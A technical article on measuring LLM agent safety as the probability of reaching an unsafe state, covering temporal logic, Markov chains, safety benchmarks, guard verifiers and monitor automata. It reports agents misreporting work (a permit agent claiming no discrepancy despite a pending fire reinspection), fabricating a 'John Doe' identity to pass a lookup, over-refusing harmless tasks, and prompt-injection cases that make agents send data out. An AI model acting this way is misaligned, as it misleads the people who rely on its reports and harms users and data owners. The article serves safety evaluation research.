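# Measuring LLM agent safety as the probability of reaching an unsafe state

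## Agents, runs and the language of safety properties

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a mailbox, a database or a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. A task may take many such actions, so harm often comes from a sequence of steps that each look ordinary on their own. The same agent may handle a task safely on one attempt and unsafely on the next.

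Probabilistic model checking is a set of methods for analyzing systems that move step by step and partly at random. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them and writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. A program then computes the probability that the system meets the requirement. For agents, the central quantity is the reachability probability, which is the probability that a run, from the start of a task to its end, ever enters an unsafe state.

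### The agent loop and what a run records

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the loop down in three symbols. At step $k$ the model receives a context $C_k$, which holds every earlier message. It produces a response $G_k$, which may contain reasoning, text and tool calls. The environment returns $R_k$, typically the output of a tool, and the next context includes both. A run of $K$ steps is then the sequence

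$$C_1, G_1, R_1, G_2, R_2, \dots, G_K, R_K.$$

One step is one turn of this loop, so it may contain thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. The notation fits agents that only add to their context. Bjarnason and colleagues left out the many products that compress the older part of the context once the whole grows long.

A run's transcript can leave out things that happened. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript (all outputs, tool calls and results) from the outcome (the final condition of the environment). For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The distinction also matters for safety, because a script the agent starts can upload a file without the upload appearing in the transcript. The state of a run therefore has to cover everything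 about the agent and its environment that affects what can happen next: the context, the files on disk, the contents of the database and the permissions in force.

### Why the same task gives different runs

At each step, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. A higher temperature setting makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, the output can vary between runs because rounding errors in the arithmetic depend on the hardware and on how a server batches requests. The rest of the loop adds more variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists ambiguous task wording, tool errors, retry policies, timeouts and the external environment among the causes. If a human or simulated user takes part, their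 replies also differ between runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from software projects. They tested three coding models with two scaffolds (the software that carries messages between model and tools) and two temperature settings, running every combination ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical repetitions, and some spread remained even at temperature 0.

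Runs usually diverge within the first 1% of their length. In one pair at temperature 0, the model had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. At the 94th, one run began a plan to search for the class and the other a plan to check the source code. The first run then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and passed.

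Averages over hundreds of tasks hide most of this variation. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points between repetitions. But it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% on all five, so about 37% of tasks had both successes and failures. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, also shows little variation between averages. Three complete repetitions, each with a fresh environment, simulated user and agent, gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for two models. Grading a fixed set of runs three times gave 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three repetitions are few, but the judge, a model that grades the runs, seems to have added about as much noise as the agents did.

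These scores all measure success, but there is little reason to expect safety to vary less from run to run. A run that searches a whole directory may come across a file of passwords that another run of the same task never opens.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists use the word "safety" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement in 1977: a safety property, by which something bad never happens, and a liveness property, by which something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned the distinction into mathematics. They treat a run $\sigma$ as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run stops, and a property $P$ as the set of runs that satisfy it. $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

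$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any continuation. In words, every violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes later can undo it. "The agent never emails customer data to an outside address" is of this kind. Once the email has gone, an apology doesn't repair the run.

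A liveness property is one that every unfinished run can still satisfy, whatever has happened so far. An example is "The customer eventually receives an answer." A log of 500 steps without an answer does not show a violation, because the answer might come at step 501. A log can therefore prove a violation while the agent is still running if the property is a safety property, but never if it is a pure liveness property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed requirement can always be split into these two parts, and only the safety part can be shown to be violated by a log of an unfinished run.

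The technical definition of a safety property does not involve harm. "The agent always writes in French" is a safety property, while "the agent eventually raises the alarm after a break-in" is a liveness property, although most people would call it a safety requirement. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property in the technical sense too. If the alarm must come within 20 steps of the break-in, an agent that stays silent through the 20th step has violated the requirement, and nothing it does later can undo the violation.

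### The temporal operators

The notation for such requirements goes back to Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Programmers had usually judged a program by the result it gave when it stopped. That test is useless for an operating system, which is not supposed to stop, and Pnueli wanted a way to reason about what such a program does along the way. He adapted two operators from an existing logic of tenses: G, "henceforth always", and F, "at some point, now or later". With them he could write $G(p \Rightarrow Fq)$, every request eventually gets its response. The notation that grew out of this work is linear temporal logic, or LTL. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run. The operators that matter most for agents are these, with "!" for "not":

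| Formula | How to read it | A tool-use requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `G !deleted` | always not deleted | The agent never deletes the backup |
| `F answered` | eventually answered | The customer gets an answer at some point |
| `!sent U approved` | not sent until approved | No data goes outside before approval, and approval does come |
| `!sent W approved` | not sent, weak until approved | No data goes outside before approval, which may never come |
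| `F<=20 answered` | answered within 20 steps | The customer gets an answer by step 20 |

The two versions of "until" are easy to confuse. Suppose the manager never approves the transfer and the agent, correctly, sends nothing. That run violates the formula with U, because U also requires that approval arrive, so an evaluator who uses U will count cautious runs as violations. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that combines a safety part (nothing happens out of order) with a liveness part (the awaited event happens). PRISM's *The P operator*, part of the manual for a widely used probabilistic model checker, defines weak until, W, as either an ordinary until or the first condition holding forever. The rule "never send data outside before approval" therefore needs W.

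Work on agents already uses this vocabulary. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, treats an agent's plan as a finite sequence of tool actions and a safety property as a temporal-logic formula that the resulting run satisfies or breaks. One example is an ordering rule that requires authentication before data access. Because this check applies to a single run, an agent that produces different runs for the same task also needs a probability that a run satisfies the property.

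### Markov chains, open choices and the probability operator

The simplest model that supplies such probabilities is a Markov chain: a set of states, a starting state and, for each state, fixed probabilities of moving to the others. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the run reached it. Labels such as "approved" or "unsafe" mark the states where a condition holds. The probability of any finite stretch of a run is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and these products determine the probability of every property of whole runs (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014, *Probably Safe or Live*).

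If an agent's state includes the full context and the full environment, the agent satisfies the condition about the route almost by definition, because the state contains everything from the past that still matters. But there are then far too many possible states to list.

Some choices in a model have no known probabilities. For example, the sender of an email may be an attacker who picks the wording most likely to mislead the agent. A Markov decision process (MDP) leaves such choices unspecified, and a policy is a complete rule for making them. Each policy turns the MDP into a model with definite probabilities, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state has a range across policies. In PRISM, `Pmin` and `Pmax` denote the two ends of this range. For an agent under attack, the relevant query is `Pmax=?[F unsafe]`, which gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state when the attacker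 makes the best possible choices.

Pnueli had left numbers aside: he noted the question whether a system responds within microseconds or within seconds, and did not pursue it. In 1994 Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published a logic with both deadlines and probabilities, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Its central device is the operator P, which wraps a condition on runs and compares the probability of that condition with a bound. PRISM's *Property specification* also allows a question mark in place of the bound. For a Markov chain, two formulas then carry most of the weight:

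- `P=?[F unsafe]`: what is the probability that a run ever reaches an unsafe state?
- `P<=0.01[F unsafe]`: that probability is at most 0.01.

The first formula returns a number, and the second returns true or false. Since a run either reaches an unsafe state or avoids them all, the second formula is equivalent to `P>=0.99[G !unsafe]`.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state can differ from the probability of reaching one within $h$ steps. Katoen and colleagues use a small chain in which the first state repeats with probability 0.2, leads to a state *b* with probability 0.4 and leads to a harmless dead end with probability 0.4. The probability of having reached *b* is 0.4 after one step, 0.48 after two and 0.496 after three. It approaches 0.5, the probability of ever reaching *b*, but stays below it after any finite number of steps. If *b* is the unsafe state, the chain meets an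 upper bound of 0.45 over one step but not over two, so a safety figure is incomplete without its horizon. The probability within $h$ steps is never higher than the probability of ever reaching the state, and the two are equal when every run ends by step $h$, as under a hard step limit.

Katoen and colleagues show that a limit of "at most $p$" on the probability of reaching a state is itself a safety property. If the limit is broken, an evaluator can prove it with a finite set of finite runs whose probabilities add up to more than $p$. A limit of "strictly less than $p$" lacks this guarantee. For example, the same small chain breaks the limit "less than 0.5", but no finite set of its runs is enough to prove it.

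### What has to be fixed before the probability exists

The model determines only some of the probabilities in the chain, and the deployment configuration (the sampling settings, the prompt, the tools, the environment and the distribution of tasks) determines the rest. A given model therefore has no single probability of leaking data. Anthropic makes the related point that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its scaffold together.

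Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's success rate can change substantially with its scaffold or temperature. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the benchmark's tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other, at the same temperature. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in a single scaffold. Since a change of scaffold can nearly halve the success rate, an unsafe-run probability measured in one configuration is weak evidence about another.

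Even with the configuration settled, the probability is an average over several things at once. Write $p(t)$ for the probability that a run on task $t$ becomes unsafe. This already averages over the random draws of tokens and over what the environment may contain or return: search results, tool errors, the replies of ordinary users. If task $t$ turns up with frequency $w(t)$, the overall figure is

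$$p = \sum_t w(t)\,p(t).$$

A Markov chain can include this last average by making its first move a random draw of the task.

The choice of $w$ tends to get less attention than it deserves. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, addresses it for question-and-answer benchmarks. The report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions, which is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. For agents, this is the difference between "unsafe in 1% of runs on these 200 tasks" and "unsafe in 1% of runs on the tasks our customers bring".

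The same average can also describe very different behaviour. NIST reports that a set of models scored about 83% on each of two groups of questions, puzzles about small tables and judgements on formal arguments. Results on the puzzles varied more from question to question, and less between repeated attempts at the same question, than results on the arguments. Similarly, an agent with a 1% chance of a leak on every task and an agent that leaks every time on one task in a hundred have the same value of `P=?[F unsafe]`. The second agent has a fault that an engineer can find and repair, but until then a user who needs that one task will get a leak every time, despite the low average.

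### An email agent with four states

A small invented example makes these definitions concrete. An agent answers requests using a company mailbox. It begins in state S, in which it has read nothing confidential. In state D it has read confidential data and still holds it in context. In state U it has sent that data to an outside address, and in state E it has finished without doing so. At each step it moves with these probabilities:

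| From | to S | to D | to U | to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (start) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D (has read confidential data) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| U (data sent out) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E (ended safely) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

U is the only unsafe state, and the agent must pass through D to reach it. Once the agent enters U or E, it stays there, following Alpern and Schneider's method of repeating the last state. Each run must satisfy `G !U`, which means that the agent never reaches U.

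The four-state example represents a real agent only under strong assumptions. The chance of a leak from D must be 0.05 at every step, regardless of how long ago the agent read the data or what the current email contains. If an attacker writes that email, this probability is no longer fixed and the example becomes an MDP.

The chain fails the requirement `P<=0.01[F U]`, and two short runs are enough to prove it. The run S, D, U has probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which already equals the limit, and the run S, S, D, U adds 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.007, for a total of 0.017. The exact value of `P=?[F U]` also includes infinitely many other runs, because the agent can stay in S or D for any number of steps, but solving two linear equations gives it.

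## What agent safety benchmarks measure now

For the email agent, we can calculate the probability of a leak from the table of moves. Nobody has such a table for a real agent, so evaluators run the agent on a set of test tasks and count the unsafe results. The count estimates a different probability depending on what the evaluators score. Some benchmarks check how a run ends, and others judge the whole run. Tests of guards, which are programs or models that check an agent's actions before they take effect, often score one action at a time.

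### Scoring how a run ends

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, put an agent in the role of a customer-service worker. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow written company rules while it looks up and changes records. The retail part has 115 tasks, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. At the end of the conversation, a program compares the database with the correct final state. The run's score $R_i$ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and the success rate over $N$ runs is

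$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i.$$

It estimates the probability that a run ends in the goal state. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks.

*AgentDojo* (2024) applies the same method to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email. It started with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Each case pairs a user's request, such as summarizing unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the calendar to an outside server. After the run, a fixed function inspects the environment to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved, so no model has to judge the result. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 of these combinations and describes a control in which the agent also receives the attacker's task as an ordinary request, which shows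 whether the agent can do the task at all.

If the harm is permanent, checking the final state gives the reachability probability. The email agent can never leave state U once it enters, so its final state shows whether it ever leaked. But a final-state check can miss an unsafe state if the agent can undo what it did. An agent that makes a customer list public for ten minutes and then private again leaves the same final permissions as an agent that never changed them.

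*AgentHarm* (2024) tests how agents respond when users openly ask for something harmful. Its tasks take several tool calls and use simple stand-ins for real tools. It keeps 30% of the tasks private to keep them out of training data. The score includes capability, so an agent scores high only if it accepts the request and carries it out well. This is a reasonable measure of what a malicious user would gain, but it can understate how often an agent breaks a rule, since an agent that attempts every harmful task and fails at all of them still scores fairly low.

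### Scoring the whole run

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-SafetyBench*, tested 16 agents on 2,000 cases in 349 environments, and none achieved a safety score above 60%. A judge model labels each complete interaction safe or unsafe. The original evaluation used one run per case with greedy decoding (temperature 0). Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, object that deployed agents almost never use greedy decoding, and that unsafe behavior tends to occur in the less probable runs. They propose searching through the possible runs instead. At a minimum, a greedy score measures an agent configured differently from the one users get.

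*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to write most of its 1,072 scenarios and to play a user who pushes the agent to overstep its authority. In one scenario, an agent handling a building permit checks the inspection records and finds that a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. The user presses for speed, so the agent writes a summary reporting no discrepancy, and in the third turn it moves the permit to final closeout. GPT-5.4 also serves as the judge, this time at temperature 0. It reads the whole run and labels it unsafe.

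Jia and colleagues ran each of 12 agents twice per scenario, once with a prompt in which they trusted it to work independently and once with a prompt in which they warned it against overstepping. They limited each of the 25,728 runs to four turns. On average 47.1% of runs were unsafe, with rates below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and above 80% for Llama-3.3-70B. Human labels for a sample of 160 runs matched the judge's 78.1% of the time.

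An agent can also earn a high safety score by refusing too much. To distinguish good judgment from general caution, *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents each task in four versions with the same tools and workflow: openly harmful, harmful but routine-looking, plainly harmless, and harmless but suspicious-looking. In one set, about a $50,000 invoice, the harmless but suspicious-looking request is to "inject a fabricated invoice" into a log in an isolated test environment. The harmful but routine-looking request, presented as audit preparation, is to put an altered amount into the company's real financial system.

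A thousand such sets give 4,000 tasks, and each of 17 configurations attempted each task once. A judge model rates all the tool calls in a run, together with the resulting state, from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (no material risk), and a rating of 2 or more counts as safe. GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.5% of the routine-looking harmful tasks but completed only 28.7% of the suspicious-looking harmless ones. Kimi K3 was just as safe and completed 58.7%, so this level of safety doesn't require refusing as much as GPT-5.5 did. The small model SmolLM3-3B was safe on 78.7% of the harmful tasks and completed 4.6% of the harmless ones. Much of its safety probably comes from being unable to do the work.

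*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit definition of an unsafe run. The study gave five models harmful requests from three benchmarks, with and without skills, which are reusable written instructions for jobs such as publishing a post. A run is unsafe if the agent executes at least one action that violates a safety criterion, so proposed actions that a guard stops don't count. The study separately counted runs in which the agent completed the harmful goal, and the two counts can differ widely. On AgentHarm's tasks without skills, GPT-5.4-nano executed a violating action in 51.5% of runs and completed the harm in 13.9%.

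Skills raised the share of unsafe runs in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 10.3 percentage points. Of 151 requests that the agent handled safely without skills, it handled 50 unsafely with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent never finished the harmful task, so a benchmark that scored only completed harm would have missed them. Eleven requests went from unsafe to safe. Zhang, Shen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of the changes in both directions are probably ordinary variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 15 combinations.

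### "Any violation in the run" as a reachability estimate

These whole-run scores count a run if something bad happens at any point in it. Write $v_{i,k} = 1$ if step $k$ of run $i$ contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The label for the run and the score for $N$ runs are then

$$V_i = \max_k v_{i,k}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i.$$

This is already an estimate of `P=?[F<=h unsafe]`, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps, where $h$ is the longest run that the benchmark allows. The same set of runs gives a different probability if the evaluator counts a different event:

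| Score | A run counts if | Probability estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | the environment is in an unsafe state when the run ends | `P=?[F (end & unsafe)]` |
| Completed harm | the agent achieves the whole harmful goal | `P=?[F harm_done]` |
| Any violation | at least one step breaks a criterion | `P=?[F<=h unsafe]` |

Yang and colleagues define a well-calibrated agent as one that completes as many authorized tasks as possible while keeping the expected share of unsafe runs at or below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. This limit is the PCTL bound `P<=ε[F unsafe]` averaged over the tasks, except that their formula also counts forbidden actions that the agent proposes but doesn't carry out. Their results table gives percentages but no value of $\varepsilon$ or margins of error.

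Papers often omit the horizon too. Zhang, Shen and colleagues state no step limit for their runs. Jia and colleagues do, and they tested its effect by running 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% (78 runs) to 49.4% (89 runs). More than half of the increase came from the 35 scenarios designed to expose errors that build up over many steps, where the rate rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. The ten-turn runs were new runs rather than continuations, so part of the difference may be chance. Still, the two percentages estimate different quantities, `P=?[F<=4 unsafe]` and `P=?[F<=10 unsafe]`.

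The choice of tasks matters at least as much. ForesightSafety-SAGE has 67 scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk, and AgentBoundary has its own mix of risk categories, but neither mix follows real-world frequency. In the notation of the previous section, the designers chose the weights $w(t)$. The average of 47.1% is therefore the chance of an unsafe run on deliberately difficult tasks with a manipulative user, and the chance in a normal week of office work could be far lower. With a determined attacker it could be higher, because GPT-5.4 in the role of the user is only one of the policies an attacker might follow. Apart from sampling error, the result is therefore a lower bound on `Pmax`.

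AgentBoundary also provides evidence that safety, like success, depends on the scaffold. DeepSeek V4 Pro was unsafe on 16.4% of the routine-looking harmful tasks in the standard setup and on 5.7% in a different scaffold, DeepSeek Harness. Each group had about 1,000 tasks, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-5.5's unsafe rate stayed between 0.5% and 1.1% across three scaffolds.

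A smaller problem is that some papers exclude runs from the denominator. Yang and colleagues exclude any run that the judge failed to score, and Zhang, Shen and colleagues exclude runs with an unresolved judgment and no identified violation. If the excluded runs are unsafe more often than the others, the published rate is too low.

### Repeated runs and pass^k

Yao and colleagues introduced a second score, pass^k, with τ-bench. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. A customer-service agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time, so one success in several attempts is of little use. In 2024, the best agents scored below 25% on pass^8 in the retail domain. The 15.5% of coding tasks that DeepSWE-preview solved on all five attempts is a pass^5 score.

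To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task $n$ times, where $n$ is at least $k$, and counts the successes $c$. *CAST* (2026), which describes a method for training tool-calling agents, uses this procedure on τ-bench. The estimate for one task is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With six successes in eight runs and $k = 2$, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the estimate is 0.54. Squaring the success rate of 6/8 would give 0.56, but squaring slightly overestimates on average.

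The safety counterpart counts safe runs in place of successful ones. If $u$ of the $n$ runs are unsafe, then

$$\binom{n-u}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

estimates $(1-p(t))^k$, the probability that all $k$ runs of task $t$ stay safe. The average over tasks can distinguish agents that the simple rate cannot. Consider the two agents from the previous section that both leak data in 1% of runs. The agent with a 1% chance on every task gets through eight runs of a task without a leak 92.3% of the time. The agent that always leaks on one task in a hundred gets through 99% of the time, because repeating a safe task adds no risk and repeating the faulty one only reproduces the same leak. An evaluator who has one run per task, as in Agent-SafetyBench and AgentBoundary, can't compute this score for any $k$ above 1.

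### Blocking actions and the safe success rate

Success and safety can also be combined in one score. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, define the safe success rate as

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,(1 - V_i),$$

the share of runs that reach the goal without a single violation. It estimates `P=?[(F done) & (G !unsafe)]`, which has a liveness part and a safety part. Separate rates for success and safety don't determine it. If 90% of runs succeed and 90% are safe, anything from 80% to 90% may be both.

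They used the score to study guards on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. The agents ran on two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three setups. In the first, the agent's tool calls took effect at once. The second added a planning step and a verifier, which was a further prompt to the same model that approved or rejected each proposed action. The third also gave the verifier the company's rules. The agent could revise a rejected proposal, but after three attempts in a turn, the last proposal went through even if the verifier had rejected it. Each model ran every task three times in each setup, for 2,970 runs in total. The agents ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, with a limit of 15 turns for GPT-OSS-20B and 30 for GLM-4-9B.

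A script then searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changing records before checking the customer's identity, carrying out an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, and inventing data such as customer numbers. The results for the first and third setups, in percent of runs, were:

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
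|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The study is best known for finding that the verifier blocked 94.1% of unsafe actions for GPT-OSS-20B in the retail domain, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. The first number is a score for single actions. It is the share of unsafe proposals that the verifier blocked, and it estimates the probability that an unsafe proposal is blocked. The second number is a score for whole runs. If the verifier blocks three unsafe actions in a run but lets a fourth through, the run adds three successes to the first score but counts as unsafe in the second.

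The table shows that the safe success rate was between 0 and 2.6% without a verifier, and that adding one left it unchanged or raised it slightly, so blocking doesn't explain the low rate. The rate was also limited by the models, which completed at most 28.7% of tasks, safely or not. The setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without.

Sah and colleagues argue that so many unsafe runs remained because the agents couldn't find a permitted way forward after a rejection. Recovery rates ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B in simpler tasks to almost zero in complex retail tasks. The rule that let the last proposal through had little effect because it applied in only 28 runs.

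The logs and prompts suggest another cause. In the retail domain, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs contained invented data. In one run without a verifier, the customer hesitated to share identifying details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the invented identity, and the run received the full success score. The verifier's instructions would have allowed this call, because they required approval of any tool that searches for a customer. A guard can therefore block nearly every violation its instructions cover and still leave most runs unsafe if the audit counts a violation that those instructions permit.

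Dantas and colleagues point out that the finding rests on this one study and needs independent replication. In the nearest comparison, Zhang, Shen and colleagues added a guard that ended the run whenever it blocked an action. On LPS-Bench, a set of long computer-use tasks, the guard cut the share of unsafe runs for an agent with skills from 66.2% to 20.0%, while success on harmless tasks fell from 60.0% to 52.3%. But they measured safety and success on different requests, so their results don't include a safe success rate to compare with the τ-bench figures.

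### When a simple score is enough

Simple scores have advantages. A program that checks the final database costs almost nothing to run and returns the same result every time. Even a crude check of the run can come close to a judge model. Jia and colleagues also counted the runs in which the agent called any tool on a fixed list of unsafe tools. This check agreed with each of four judge models on roughly 81% to 85% of runs, while the judges mostly agreed with one another on a little over 85%. It also ranked the agents in much the same order as the judges did. That is probably good enough for a developer who wants to know whether last week's change made the agent worse.

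Running each task once also makes good use of a limited number of runs when the goal is to estimate the average risk over a large population of tasks. With 1,000 runs, testing 1,000 different tasks once each gives a more precise average than testing 100 tasks ten times each, because further runs of the same task add less information about the rest of the population. Repetition is worthwhile when the question is about a particular task or about consistency.

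Sometimes the harm is a single act. If an agent must never delete the production database, the evaluator can use the log or the final state to check whether it did, without a judge. Rules about order are harder to check. An agent that changes a customer's address before verifying their identity may use only permitted tools and leave the database in the correct state. To find that violation, the evaluator needs a rule that checks the order of the steps in the run.

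## Defining and detecting an unsafe run

A program that checks a rule about the order of steps has to keep track of what has already happened in the run. A monitor automaton does this with a small set of states. It reads the log one step at a time and moves to a violation state as soon as the run breaks the rule. An evaluator needs several stages to turn a sentence in a policy document into such a monitor, and can make a mistake at each one.

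### From a written policy to a verdict

The retail policy in τ-bench requires an agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that breaks this rule. A customer, Sofia Li, asks to return a digital camera and gives an order number. The agent, working behind a guard model, immediately looks up the order and reveals its details, so anyone who knew the order number could have obtained them.

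The evaluator first chooses the recorded facts that the rule refers to. Let `verified` be true at a step where the agent looks up a customer and the tool finds one, and let `opened` be true at a step where the agent retrieves an order. Kamath and colleagues also require the customer found to be the owner of the order. Without that condition, an attacker could prove their own identity and then read somebody else's order.

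The formula is `!opened W verified`, with weak until because the agent may never verify the customer. The monitor for this formula has three states, and each row below gives its next state:

| Current state | After `verified` | After `opened` | After any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked (start) | Unlocked | Violation | Locked |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

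In Sofia Li's run, the first tool call moves the monitor from "locked" to "violation". The monitor can never leave that state, even if the agent later restores the database, so the evaluator only has to check the monitor's final state. The share of runs that end in "violation" estimates `P=?[F violation]`.

A run that involves several orders needs a separate copy of the monitor for each order. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent that must check the distance between two cities before booking. A check of Toronto to Chicago must not allow a booking from Toronto to Montreal, so *MENTOR* tracks every pair of cities separately. The same applies to orders and customers, so the number of monitor states grows with the number of items in the run.

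Even a correct monitor can miss an unsafe run if it doesn't receive the relevant facts. In the τ-bench run where an agent looked up an invented "John Doe", the tool found a customer, so `verified` would be true. To catch that run, the evaluator also needs a record of whether the name and postcode had appeared in the customer's messages.

### Deadlines as a countdown

Many rules require a response within a fixed time, such as raising an alarm within 20 steps of a break-in. The general form is `G (trigger => F<=K response)`: every trigger must get a response within $K$ steps. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a system that predicts violations while an agent is running, define a monitor for such rules:

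- In `idle`, no trigger is waiting for a response. A trigger that gets no immediate response moves the monitor to `wait(K)`.
- In `wait(i)`, a response returns the monitor to `idle`. Any other step moves it to `wait(i-1)`.
- In `wait(0)`, a response still returns it to `idle`, and any other step moves it to `viol`, which is permanent.

A single countdown can cover several triggers if one response answers them all, because the oldest trigger has the earliest deadline. If each trigger needs its own response, each needs a separate countdown.

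Read literally, this definition allows one step too many. Suppose $K=2$ and the trigger comes at step 1, so the response is due by step 3. The monitor is in `wait(2)` after step 1, `wait(1)` after step 2 and `wait(0)` after step 3, so it would still accept a response at step 4. Starting the countdown at $K-1$ fixes this. The extra step hardly matters in one of Wang and colleagues' rules, which gives a self-driving car 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, to move off at a green light. But it could change the verdict for an agent limited to four turns.

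The monitor also allows a Markov chain to represent the deadline. In a Markov chain, the next move may depend only on the current state, but the agent's state alone does not record how long a trigger has been waiting. Wang and colleagues therefore pair each agent state with a monitor state and update the two together. In this combined model, called a product, the current state includes the time left, and the probability of missing a deadline is the reachability probability `P=?[F viol]`. However, a deadline of 100 steps can make the model about a hundred times larger.

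A run may also end before the countdown does. If the evaluator treats the last state as repeating forever, the time runs out and the run counts as a violation. A program that stops at the last line of the log reports no violation, which would let an agent escape any duty by ending the conversation. Anand and colleagues call an unmet requirement of this kind an open duty, and MENTOR blocks the call that ends the run until the agent has met the requirement.

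### AgentLTL and its compliance score

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, built a rule language directly on tool calls. Each step of a run is a record

$$c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i),$$

with the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position. Rules can refer to any of these, combine them with temporal operators and range over the data in the log, as in "every file the agent opens, it later closes". A program checks them, so the same log always gets the same verdict.

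AgentLTL interprets formulas on finite runs. "Eventually cite a source" is false if the run ends without a citation, and a formula requiring something to hold at the next step is false at the last step. AgentLTL enforces safety properties while the agent is working and checks pure liveness properties only when the run ends.

Some of its ready-made conditions need caution. `Before(verify, open)` is false if either tool never appears, so it would mark a run that never opens an order as a violation. Using U where the rule needs W is the same mistake. `WithinSteps` looks only at the first use of the triggering tool, so on its own it can't express a rule about every trigger.

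To score a run, Elkoussy and Perez give each rule $j$ a weight $w_j$ and calculate the share of the total weight that the run satisfies:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j\ \text{broken}} w_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The rules fall into six layers. The rule that all required calls appear in the right order has weight 4. Rules on the order of particular pairs of calls and rules on the number of calls have weight 3. Rules on the choice of branch have weight 2, rules on arguments copied from the prompt have weight 1.5, and rules on exact arguments, including calculated values, have weight 1. The low weight on exact arguments keeps one early arithmetic mistake from ruining the whole score.

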